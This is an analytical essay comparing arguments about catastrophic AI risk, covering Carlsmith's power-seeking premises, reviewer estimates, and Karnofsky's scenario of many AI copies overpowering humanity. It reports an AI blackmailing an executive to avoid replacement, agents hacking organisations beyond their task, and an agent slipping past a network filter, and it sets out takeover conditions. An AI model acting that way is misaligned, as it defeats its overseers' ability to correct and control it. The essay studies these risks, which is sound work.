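Narayanan and Kapoor leave open the possibility that AI could cause a catastrophe. They call catastrophic misalignment "(by far) the most speculative" of the risks they discuss. A risk is speculative, in their sense, if the true risk might be zero and further research could settle whether it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 because their measurements were imprecise, and better measurements resolved the question. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because the uncertainty comes from how events will unfold, and more observation is unlikely to remove it.

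They put misalignment on the asteroid's side mainly because of how organisations adopt technology. In the well-known "paperclip maximizer" thought experiment, an AI takes an order to make paperclips so literally that it seizes the world's resources. They argue that such a system would have failed at something smaller long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. For example, a robot that broke traffic laws or stole because its owner wanted paperclips would quickly be sent back to be fixed.

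This argument works well against an AI too stupid to know what people mean, but less well against Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which the AI understands what people want and uses that understanding to pass the tests. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that deception is "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. Developers can examine the inside of a system, use other AIs to detect deception, and rely on further defences outside it. They think their opponents assume that a superintelligence would defeat every such attempt, which is close to the charge that superintelligence is an unfalsifiable assumption of omnipotence. But calling deception an engineering problem settles little either, since engineers may not solve it in time.

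Alexander and his co-authors object to the category of speculative risk itself. Someone who knew the future would put the chance of nuclear war at 0% or 100%, just as with the asteroid. Real forecasters disagree widely. On Metaculus, a quarter of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 were below 16% and a quarter were above 40%. Alexander and his co-authors also compare Narayanan and Kapoor to people who dismissed Covid-19 in early March 2020 because predictions of a global pandemic still rested on unproven assumptions.

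The distinction seems sound to me, since some uncertainties shrink with research and others don't, but it is less clear whether AI belongs with the asteroid. The 2026 essay groups AI with nuclear war because the outcome depends on billions of future decisions about how to use AI. Calling a risk speculative also doesn't determine how much to do about it, since a 2% chance of an asteroid strike is a good reason to build telescopes. Narayanan and Kapoor would partly agree, as they want governments to fund research that reduces the uncertainty and to make society more resilient in ways that would help whether or not they are right.

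They think they have largely answered the versions of the argument that don't rely on superintelligence, because their defences are meant to work against any capable system, whatever its level. Stronger computer security, for instance, would help against both a human criminal and a misaligned AI. In his slides, Narayanan sums up the world's readiness for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track".

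But they leave at least one modest version without a specific answer. They say they will treat an AI that escapes from an obscure company's control and copies itself as a misalignment risk, but their discussion of misalignment covers literal-minded and deceptive systems and leaves this one out. They also decline to predict what will come after the world they describe, in which AI is far more advanced than today's. They compare this to the start of the Industrial Revolution, when it was useful to prepare for factories but futile to try to predict computers.

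### The objection from missing evidence

A critic can also accept that superintelligence is a meaningful idea but deny that there is any evidence for it. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, compares Good and Bostrom's argument with the record up to November 2025. He finds no case of sustained self-improvement. Experiments produced modest gains that levelled off after a cycle or two, and people made every major advance in model design. Performance rose smoothly with computing power, without sudden acceleration. Annual spending on research and development grew from $52 billion to about $250 billion, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

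The MMLU figures are weak evidence of diminishing returns, because scores can't exceed 100% and gains have to shrink as models approach that limit. Smooth progress doesn't rule out an explosion either. Alexander and his co-authors point out that exponential growth is continuous and that their own model has no sudden jumps. El Louadi concedes that his data don't exclude a later acceleration, and that concession matters more because the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads has since risen. His stronger point is that nobody had seen the process the argument depends on, and the evidence to autumn 2026 still doesn't show an explosion.

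El Louadi also objects on political grounds. Following Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff, two critics of the technology industry, he argues that talk of extinction distracts people from the concentration of computing power and wealth in a few companies. That may be true, but a risk can be a convenient distraction and still be real. Narayanan and Kapoor share much of his concern about concentrated power, but their case rests on different evidence. Any sign that AI has begun to improve itself would weaken El Louadi's case, while theirs is meant to hold even if progress is rapid, because they think the limits on AI's power lie outside the machine. They wrote in their guide that neither disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 nor a breakthrough the next day should change anyone's mind about their view.

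### The argument without the word

In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined". They think it is incoherent if it means a position on a single scale of intelligence. If it means AI that greatly outperforms people using AI, they think it is impossible, or at best possible in only a few tasks.

Neither claim refutes the argument for catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor drop the word "intelligence", say that things become "much clearer", and then describe a worry about capable systems gaining power and escaping control. This restates the argument and probably improves it, because it separates what a machine can do from what people allow it to do. Alexander and his co-authors doubt that the disagreement depends much on the definition, for the same reason. Any refutation has to rest on the claim that people can stop capable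 systems from becoming powerful.

Capability and power are not completely separate, however, because some capabilities are ways of getting power. A system that is good at breaking into computers, making money or winning people's trust may be able to extend its own permissions. Let c be an AI's capability, k the quality of the controls around it, and g(c, k) the probability that it gains enough power to cause a catastrophe. Better controls lower g, and for given controls more capability probably raises it. Narayanan and Kapoor think g can stay low as c grows, because defenders can use AI to improve k as well. The AI Futures Project thinks c will eventually be too high for any controls that people are likely to build. In these terms, a superintelligence as Yudkowsky and Soares define it is a system whose c is so high that g is close to 1 whatever k is. That idea is coherent, but whether any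 system will ever fit it is an open question that redefining intelligence doesn't answer.

The two camps also disagree about what their main disagreement is. Alexander and his co-authors think it is whether AI will soon improve itself to a level at which present-day calculations no longer apply. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this "mostly talks past" them, because no improvement in a system's design can remove obstacles outside the system. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor were preparing a joint statement with the *AI 2027* team on the points where they agree, and planned to turn their own set of AI tests into an early warning of capabilities that could transform the world.

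In a footnote in the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. If external controls worked equally well at every level of capability, self-improvement would make no difference to the thesis. Their confidence in those controls therefore depends at least partly on how capable AI becomes.

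## The view that capable, planning, strategically aware systems are enough

Narayanan and Kapoor think the worry about AI becomes clearer when people talk about capability and power instead of intelligence. Carlsmith (2021), who shares the worry, had made roughly that change four years earlier in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He describes the AI he fears by three properties, none of which is superintelligence. He then sets out six premises that lead from such systems to an existential catastrophe by 2070, and gives a probability for each. He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research.

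### The three properties

Carlsmith calls these AIs APS systems, because they have advanced capability, plan as agents and are strategically aware.

Carlsmith says an AI has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world when done very well. His examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. This is a much weaker requirement than Bostrom's "virtually all domains", so an AI that beat every human hacker but couldn't run a warehouse might qualify. The AI may also consist of many smaller programs, as long as together they automate the task more or less completely.

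Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. Carlsmith's central example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. The standard is low enough that AlphaGo and, as he understands them, various self-driving cars meet it. Thermostats and forest fires don't, and neither does a program that writes an excellent business plan on request, unless it uses plans to choose its own actions. He was unsure whether language models like GPT-3 meet it, because one can't tell from their output alone whether anything like planning produced it.

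An agent has strategic awareness if the model it plans with represents reasonably accurately what would happen if it gained and kept power over people and the real world. Roughly, it could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the Go board. Carlsmith didn't think self-driving cars had it either.

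An AI's ability to plan and its strategic awareness affect whether it would see a reason to seek power. If it did seek power, its capability would affect whether anyone should worry.

### Six premises and their probabilities

Carlsmith calls behaviour misaligned only if it comes from a problem with the AI's objectives. A trading program that loses money because it misjudged a share price is merely incompetent. One that makes money and quietly moves it to an account of its own is misaligned. With that in place, his argument runs as follows:

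1. By 2070, it will be possible and financially feasible to build APS systems (65%).
2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do, but that still look attractive enough to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
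5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it has permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. This will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, so they can be multiplied:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

This gives about 5%, and Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. With low and high figures for the premises, he got totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note raising the total to more than 10%, but gave no new figures for the separate premises.

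He accepts the second premise mainly because planning and awareness are useful. Someone who wants an AI to run a company wants it to understand the company's situation and act on a plan. But several simpler programs might do the job together, with one proposing plans, another predicting earnings and a third checking whether a panel of human judges would find the plan legal and ethical. People could take over some of the steps. The combination might still be an APS system, even if none of its parts is. Most of his 20% doubt comes from the possibility that useful work won't need APS systems.

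He is least sure what to think about the third premise. Developers will test their systems and have good reasons not to release one they can't control. But an AI that wants to be deployed has a reason to behave well in tests, and some developers will take risks that others wouldn't. On the fifth premise, he points out that $1 trillion in damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far less severe than humans losing control over the future.

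Much of the uncertainty behind the 5% estimate is about whether anyone will build these systems. Someone in 2026 who considers the first two premises settled and keeps Carlsmith's other four figures would get about 10%.

### From a bad objective to a bid for power

Suppose an AI runs the electricity grid for two towns, and a flaw in its objectives leads it to supply only town A during certain storms. This could do serious harm, but the operators can notice and fix the fault. It becomes harder to correct if the AI breaks into other computers to work out how to supply town A better, or resists when the operators try to disconnect it. Carlsmith concentrates on power-seeking because people can usually correct a harmful system that doesn't resist.

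His version of instrumental convergence connects the two cases. It holds that if an APS system plans strategically in pursuit of a problematic objective, we should by default expect it to seek power in unintended ways in at least some physically possible circumstances. He treats it as a separate question whether the system will do so in the circumstances it actually meets. For example, an AI that would seize a data centre only if nobody watched it for a year may never go unwatched that long.

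Carlsmith treats this as an empirical claim that could turn out false. Training might produce a grid AI that never considers plans that involve seizing power. He would welcome that but finds it hard to count on, because the AI would have to be able to see that seizing power would help and still ignore this every time.

One objection is that most people plan and understand power but aren't especially power-hungry. Carlsmith replies that it makes little sense for most people to devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. If he is right, whether an agent seeks power depends on how hard power is to get as well as on the agent's character. A more capable AI would therefore be more likely both to find seeking power worthwhile and to succeed at it.

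### What Carlsmith leaves out

Carlsmith uses "intelligence" for a loose cluster of abilities such as planning, learning and communicating. He says very little depends on the word, and invites anyone who dislikes it to substitute the list. His argument therefore doesn't need a single scale of intelligence, so Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of such a scale does little to weaken it. He also says that APS systems need not be human-level AI, AGI or superintelligence.

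He also thinks that a fast takeoff, a break from earlier trends, one actor pulling far ahead, an intelligence explosion, or an AI that improves itself could each make things worse, but that serious risk can arise without any of them. A single AI doesn't have to take control. No single person or institution rules the world, yet chimpanzees have no say in how people run it, and humanity could end up in the same position among many competing AIs.

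Bostrom explains the AI's rise to power by its large lead, while Carlsmith explains much of it by the AI's usefulness and by competition among people. He imagines superintelligent chimpanzees who don't care about helping people, but who will design vaccines, clean energy technology and military strategies in return for food and entertainment. When a pandemic breaks out, people will want to use them, even if they know the chimpanzees would seize power under some conditions. Anyone who refuses will lose elections and markets to those who don't. The chimpanzees could gain a great deal of influence without attacking anyone. The story illustrates well why people might hand over power, but it doesn't show how little ability is needed, because these chimpanzees are superintelligent.

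He expects people to get warnings before a disaster, when weaker systems make clumsy attempts to lie, escape or acquire resources, but the warnings may not be enough. Developers who penalise an AI for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies they would catch, and some developers will carry on despite the warnings because they see less risk or more profit than others do. He gives the example of climate change, which got worse for decades after scientists had largely agreed about it.

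### How much capability the argument still needs

Carlsmith starts from a broader picture in which building agents "much more intelligent than humans" is playing with fire. In a footnote, he says that a full version of this picture may require machines to automate more of human thought than his definition of advanced capability requires.

He also admits that he set the threshold low enough to include some systems that might not be very threatening on their own, or even in aggregate. He has never heard a good capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for danger, and he doubts that one exists.

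So the three properties aren't enough to produce a catastrophe, and Carlsmith doesn't claim that they are. Imagine an AI that persuades voters better than any human campaigner, plans its campaigns and understands what political power is for. If its owner can switch it off, it may never threaten anyone outside politics. A low threshold makes the first premise easier to satisfy, but it leaves more for the fourth and fifth to establish. Between a system that its owner can stop and a set of systems that nobody can stop, there must be more capability, more systems or weaker defences. Carlsmith's 40% for the fifth premise is partly a guess about whether that gap will close. (In another footnote he says he would favour a stricter threshold if he needed a precise one, and such a change could alter the probabilities.)

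### What the reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers to criticise the report and give their own probability for each premise. In his answers to the *Alignment report reviewer questions*, AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel called APS a large improvement on terms such as AGI, but he put the overall risk at only 0.4%. He questioned, among other things, whether a single neural network and a vast collection of them are the same kind of planner. Thousands of people with different skills developed the International Space Station, and such work might be spread across many AIs in the same way. Studying large institutions might then help more in predicting what the AIs would do than studying individual minds. Carlsmith agreed that he might be misled here. He wrote that Google is in some sense an agent, but that treating it as a very big person would lead to many wrong predictions.

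Garfinkel also suggested defining an APS system more simply, as one that can accurately predict that certain actions would probably give it very significant, long-lasting power over its users. Carlsmith preferred his own definition, partly because he had deliberately tied capability to the power it would bring in today's world. Under that definition, an APS system might not gain much power if everyone improves their defences.

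Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, doubted that the general case works. He argued that the catastrophe depends on one of two special premises: either one AI improves so suddenly that it has no rivals, which he called "foom", or many AIs deceive people in a correlated way over a long period. Otherwise, he expected competitors to keep a misaligned AI in check, much as other countries constrain China and society constrains Amazon.

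Carlsmith replied that he needs neither premise. Several powerful AIs, each trying to maximise clicks on a different website, could keep one another in check while people were unable to compete with any of them. His main concern is that misaligned APS systems will generally be "much smarter and more capable" than people who cooperate as well as they realistically can, with whatever tools they control. This doesn't require a singleton, but it assumes far more capability than the definition of an APS system, which requires only that the system outperform the best individuals at some important tasks.

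The disagreement is partly about how long people could hold off a rogue AI using AI tools that they control but have not fully aligned. Aschenbrenner thought defensive AIs and control over computing power would help a great deal, and suggested that a navy could stop shipments of chips to a rogue system. Carlsmith thought such measures would work only temporarily, if at all. He pointed out that training an AI takes much more computing power than running it, so a rogue system might be dangerous with a small share of the world's chips.

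The table shows Carlsmith's original estimates alongside those of nine reviewers. In addition to Garfinkel and Aschenbrenner, the reviewers are the philosophers Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace, the AI researcher Neel Nanda, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who later worked on *AI 2027*.

| | Feasible by 2070 | Incentives | Alignment much harder | Over $1 trillion of damage | Disempowerment | Existential catastrophe | Overall |
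|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
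| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% |

Kokotajlo's total is more than three million times Thorstad's, although they nearly agree about when APS systems will be feasible. Thorstad's is so low mainly because he gives a 0.1% chance that alignment will be much harder and a 0.5% chance of permanent disempowerment. Wallace's total is low because he gives only a 10% chance to APS systems by 2070, though he thinks very costly failures are almost certain if the first three premises hold. An anonymous software engineer thinks alignment will probably be hard, but gives the fourth premise only a 10% chance, expecting that warnings would lead people to correct the problem.

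Several of the more worried reviewers objected to the six-step structure. If people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, each extra premise lowers the total. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to about 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. Lifland thought Carlsmith should ask how humanity could reach a safe state, not just how it could avoid a particular disaster. Nate Soares used three steps and got more than 77%. Carlsmith also tried a three-premise version and still got about 5%, though he noted that by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

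These numbers come from a small group that Open Philanthropy chose, so they don't measure expert opinion. But they show that people can accept Carlsmith's definition and still disagree about nearly everything that follows from it.

### The weakest premise and Carlsmith's 2025 restatement

Garfinkel found instrumental convergence the least convincing part of the report, and Thorstad wanted a more positive argument for it. Thorstad has since developed this criticism in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), arguing that the case for catastrophe rests on a strong version of the thesis and that none of the leading defences establishes it.

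In the electricity grid example, the weak version of the claim is that more computing power would be useful to the AI. It doesn't follow that the AI would try to get more, let alone that it would disempower humanity. It might have a safer way to supply town A, or care about other things that a conflict would put at risk.

Carlsmith has acknowledged that his discussion of instrumental convergence is one of the weakest parts of the report. He revised it more thoroughly in *When Should We Worry About AI Power-Seeking?* (2025) than in the shorter version of the report published in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). The essay builds on a framework he published in 2024. In his account, an AI would try to take over only if its agency, motives and incentives met certain conditions. It must be able to plan and must act on its plans, it must care about some outcome in the world over a long enough period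 for power to help, and it must prefer an attempted takeover to its best peaceful alternative.

A little algebra shows what the last condition involves. Let T be the value to the AI of a successful takeover, F the value of a failed one, B the value of its best peaceful alternative, and p its chance of success. If T is greater than F, an AI that simply compares expected values prefers to try when

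p > (B − F) / (T − F)

Suppose T is 100 and F is 0. If peaceful cooperation is worth 90 to the AI, it needs a better than 90% chance of success. If cooperation is worth only 20, a chance just above 20% is enough.

Carlsmith thinks the classic argument relies heavily on the assumption that AIs could take over very easily and by many different routes. If an AI is almost certain to succeed, even a slight preference for power can be enough to motivate a takeover, so almost any flaw in its motives looks dangerous. If success is less likely, the AI has a real choice, and people can influence that choice by making takeover harder or cooperation more attractive. This account seems to me better than the report's version, because it says what an AI's motives and circumstances must be like for power-seeking to be worthwhile. It also makes the argument weaker for systems near the APS threshold, many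 of which would have a poor chance of taking over the world.

### Evidence from real systems

In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) called the public evidence for catastrophe through misaligned power-seeking "concerning but inconclusive". She found strong evidence that AI systems exploit badly specified goals. For example, OpenAI rewarded an agent for hitting targets in a boat-racing game, and it went round in circles, crashing and catching fire, because that earned more points than finishing the race.

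Hadshar found less evidence that systems learn a wrong goal that matches the right one during training. Bales and colleagues describe an AI that learned to collect shields in a game with monsters and kept collecting them where there were no monsters. Hadshar knew of no public example of misaligned power-seeking. The case for expecting it rested on conceptual arguments and formal proofs. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to such proofs.

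Hadshar interviewed six researchers who work on existential risk, and no sceptics. Several told her that experiments were only a small part of their reasons for concern. This is understandable if the dangerous behaviour appears only in more capable systems, but it also means their views would change slowly if experiments kept producing no evidence of it.

In later experiments, reported in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues gave sixteen leading models access to email at fictional companies. In one scenario, a model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid replacement, so the figure doesn't predict how often models would do this in ordinary use. But nobody had told the model to blackmail anyone, and it used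 what it had learned about the executive to try to avoid being replaced.

By 2026, AI systems had broken into real organisations. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident and judged in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. If so, they sought access because it would help with a task people had given them, not out of any larger ambition. This is quite close to the mechanism Carlsmith describes, though far from an attempt to disempower humanity.

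Other break-ins are harder to interpret. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). If a model mistook a real company for part of the exercise, that mistake about its situation isn't misalignment by Carlsmith's definition.

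A test by the UK's AI Security Institute separates the two more clearly, because its targets were explicitly out of scope. The Next Web described the results in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). With OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model may have been more willing to attack or just better at completing attacks, and these figures don't show which.

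Hadshar's statement that there were no public examples is therefore out of date, at least if unauthorised hacking in pursuit of a task counts, as it does on Carlsmith's list of examples. The evidence supports Carlsmith's claim that planning systems will sometimes seek unintended access more than it supports his claim that people will fail to correct them. People discovered the attack on Hugging Face within days, and OpenAI later paused some of its training for two weeks. But on 20 September an agent in another OpenAI training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run too. So far people have been able to stop such systems once they noticed them. Carlsmith expected this of early failures, and he never claimed that later ones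 would be impossible to correct.

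## The view that large numbers of roughly human-level AIs are enough

Carlsmith's argument doesn't explain how we would get from a system that its owner can stop to a set of systems that nobody can stop. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, offers an explanation in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Karnofsky, 2022). He argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity, meaning kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, because there would be so many of them. He doesn't dispute the usual argument about superintelligence, but he thinks the danger doesn't depend on it. He compares the AIs to highly skilled humans on another planet, with a fast-growing population comparable in size to ours, who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

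Karnofsky went further in an interview that Wiblin and Harris (2023) published as *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*. He said that one can make "the entire case for being extremely concerned about AI" while assuming that AI never becomes smarter than a human. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, thought this would help people who doubt that extra intelligence brings much extra power, since they can still accept that a large enough population might win by force of numbers. (Karnofsky is married to the president of Anthropic, as he reminds listeners.)

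### The arithmetic of copies

AI developers often measure computing work in single arithmetic operations. Karnofsky takes his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, who used comparisons with biology to estimate how much computing work it would take to create and run an AI that transforms the world. He supposes that in about 2036 a company trains one human-level system, that the training takes 10³⁰ operations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. Then

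10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 317 million years

The computing power used to create the system could run about 300 million copies of it for a year each. Karnofsky puts that at 5–10% of the world's working-age population, which is about 5 billion. The copies would outnumber the American armed forces, including reserves, by more than 100 to 1.

The number of copies the company could run at once depends on how long the training took. If training kept the company's chips busy for a year, the same chips could run 317 million copies at once. To do the same training in only 100 days, the chips would have to be 3.65 times as powerful, so they could run nearly 1.2 billion copies.

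Both of Karnofsky's inputs favor a larger number of copies. He assumes that running each copy takes a tenth of the computing power in the report's central estimate, and that training uses about ten times what the report expects to be available in 2036. Using the report's central figure for both would cut the total a hundredfold, to about 3 million copies. However, Karnofsky notes that the report's central assumptions, taken together, would give more copies than his own, because they have the AI arriving later, when much more computing power would be available.

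Karnofsky starts with a few hundred million copies, which could earn money to rent more hardware and do research on running more copies on the same chips. He thinks this could quickly lead to billions of AIs with a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one.

### What the argument takes for granted

Karnofsky assumes that "for some weird reason" people consistently build AIs that coordinate to overthrow humanity. He asks only what would happen next, and leaves why AIs would want this to later posts. He doesn't explain how they would coordinate, beyond suggesting in a footnote that they could open email accounts and write to one another. In terms of the simple model of MIRI's case, he argues only that f, the chance that people fail to stop the AIs, is high.

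But the premise about coordination is also a major reason f is high. Aschenbrenner's objection to Carlsmith, that rival AIs would keep one another in check, applies here too. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power doesn't help if the AIs collectively have different goals from people and are willing to work together, because then only the total numbers and resources on each side matter. This is a good answer if one grants the premise, but the arithmetic isn't evidence that hundreds of millions of copies would take the same side.

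If they don't, the same large number of AIs could protect people. In the Wiblin and Harris interview, Karnofsky imagines a workforce of roughly human-level AIs that does the equivalent of thousands of years of alignment research in a few months. He dislikes the idea of waiting until then to solve alignment, but thinks it could work if the AIs are not yet able or willing to sabotage the research. Safe AIs might then outnumber dangerous ones, much as law-abiding people outnumber criminals.

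The term "human-level" also understates how capable these copies are. In the post, their skills are comparable to those of unusually well-paid scientists, software engineers and traders, and in the interview they are as capable as the most capable humans. No one person is as good as the best hacker, the best biologist and the best trader. A system with all those skills would still not meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, because it would only equal the best person in each field, but it would be a more formidable opponent than an ordinary skilled worker.

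This view drops superintelligence but still assumes sudden change. Karnofsky expects AI to go from near-human to very powerful in months or years, and says that without rapid change things would be "a lot less scary generally". If the population of AIs grew over fifty years, people could adapt as they went along, which is how he would normally prefer to deal with a new technology.

A takeover by large numbers of roughly human-level AIs would not have to end in extinction. Karnofsky thinks the AIs might give up very little by leaving people a pleasant life on Earth while preventing them from interfering. He says he has tried and failed to understand why MIRI is sure that everyone would die. His argument therefore supports a fear of permanent disempowerment more directly than one of extinction.

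### A country of geniuses

The best-known picture of a large AI population is Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which he defined in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) and defined the same way in 2026. Each AI would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and could do anything a person can do remotely from a computer. The resources used to train the model could run millions of copies, which would take in information and act at roughly 10–100 times human speed. The copies could work separately or together, though they might have to wait for the physical world to respond.

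In the 2026 essay, Amodei asks what a national security adviser should think if 50 million such geniuses appeared somewhere in about 2027, taking ten mental steps for every one of ours. He answers the objection that they would have no bodies by saying they could take control of existing robots or design new ones. He doubts they would even need robots, since people already do a great deal for others they have never met. Karnofsky gives much the same answer.

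These AIs are no longer human-level. Each one outperforms the best people in most fields and thinks at least ten times as fast, which comes close to what Bostrom called a speed superintelligence. Anyone who finds the country of geniuses frightening may be reacting to the genius more than to the size of the country, so the picture can't show that numbers alone are enough. (Whether even a population of ordinary AIs would count as a collective superintelligence is a separate question.)

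### From copies to workers

One can compare these populations by converting copies into full-time human workers. If N is the number of copies, s their speed relative to a person and h the hours each works in a week, then the number of worker-equivalents is

W = N × s × h / 40

A copy that never stops works 168 hours a week, or 4.2 times as long as a full-time employee. A million such copies working at human speed therefore amount to 4.2 million workers. At ten times human speed they amount to 42 million, and at a hundred times to 420 million. For comparison, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses an estimate of about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States.

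Present numbers are much smaller. Anthropic said in September 2026 that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August, as reported by Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The table puts that figure beside the others, including one from AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, where the AI Futures Project expects a leading company to be able to run about a million copies at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027, using 6% of its computing power. (Those copies are superintelligent too.)

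| Case | Copies | Speed | Hours a week | Worker-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's agents, August 2026 | 30,000 | 1× | 168 | 126,000 |
| The same agents, if ten times faster | 30,000 | 10× | 168 | 1.3 million |
| A million copies in office hours | 1 million | 1× | 40 | 1 million |
| A million copies without breaks | 1 million | 1× | 168 | 4.2 million |
| Forecast for a leading company, end of 2027 | 1 million | 50× | 168 | 210 million |
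| First human-level system, about 2036 | 300 million | 1× | 168 | 1.3 billion |
| Country of geniuses | 50 million | 10× | 168 | 2.1 billion |

Karnofsky's example has ten thousand times as many copies as Anthropic has agents. Even the figure of 126,000 is too high for Anthropic if taken literally, because Claude is not fully autonomous in any part of the work the company measured. The formula also counts hours of work without accounting for quality, and if an AI can't do a task at all, a million copies of it may not be able to either.

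A company that runs each copy ten times as fast will also have room for roughly a tenth as many on the same chips, so one shouldn't multiply a count of slow copies by a hundred to account for higher speed.

The conversion from hardware to workers is uncertain even for work that AI can do. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had enough hardware for about 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. It estimated that GPT-5 produced roughly 19 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, each day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in a working day, which implies 80 million workers. But GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens to do a programming task that takes a person an hour, which implies only 2.4 to 24 million. A third method, which compares OpenAI's chips with the computing power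 of the human brain, gives about 100,000, so the highest estimate is 800 times the lowest.

### If human-level AI comes early

Karnofsky chose 2036, a fairly early date, for his example and said that a later one would only make the numbers larger. By the same reasoning, an earlier date would make them smaller. If training the first human-level AI takes only 10²⁷ operations, the same amount of computation could run 317,000 copies for a year, assuming each copy uses as much computation as in his example. That is far fewer than the 2.1 million people who work for the world's largest employer. But a model that takes less computation to train is usually smaller and takes less to run. If the computation needed to run a model falls with the square root of the computation needed to train it, a common rule of thumb, the total is about 10 million copies.

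The stock of chips sets a limit too. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* puts the world's total in January 2026 at the equivalent of 15 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, enough for ten of Karnofsky's copies. All the AI chips in the world could therefore have run about 150 million copies, if people had used them at full capacity and for nothing else. Epoch AI assumed in its estimate for OpenAI that chips running AI models achieve only 5–30% of their capacity, which would reduce the total to between 7.5 and 45 million.

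So the objection was sound at the start of 2026, but growth in hardware is quickly weakening it. In Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, Li and Bye used projected shipments of the memory that AI chips need to estimate how many agents the hardware made from 2025 through 2027 could run. With today's most capable models, it could run 33–171 million agents at once. If these agents ran without stopping, they would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents, matching the hours of 8 billion workers. None of these models is human-level in every area, and a model that was might cost more to run.

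The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*). The capacity to run agents has recently grown faster, 4.6-fold in one year (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). At that rate it would increase tenfold in about eighteen months, so unless growth slows sharply, a shortage of chips would delay Karnofsky's scenario by a few years at most.

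The growth in the number of AIs might slow. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, but other people are using the rest, and a new population of AIs would have to outbid them to rent more hardware. Epoch AI also points out that once the top companies have most of the chips, their computing power can grow only as fast as chip production does, and annual spending is already approaching $1 trillion. A delay of a few years would matter to Karnofsky's argument, since he thinks the danger comes largely from how little time people would have to adapt.

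### Work that more workers can't speed up

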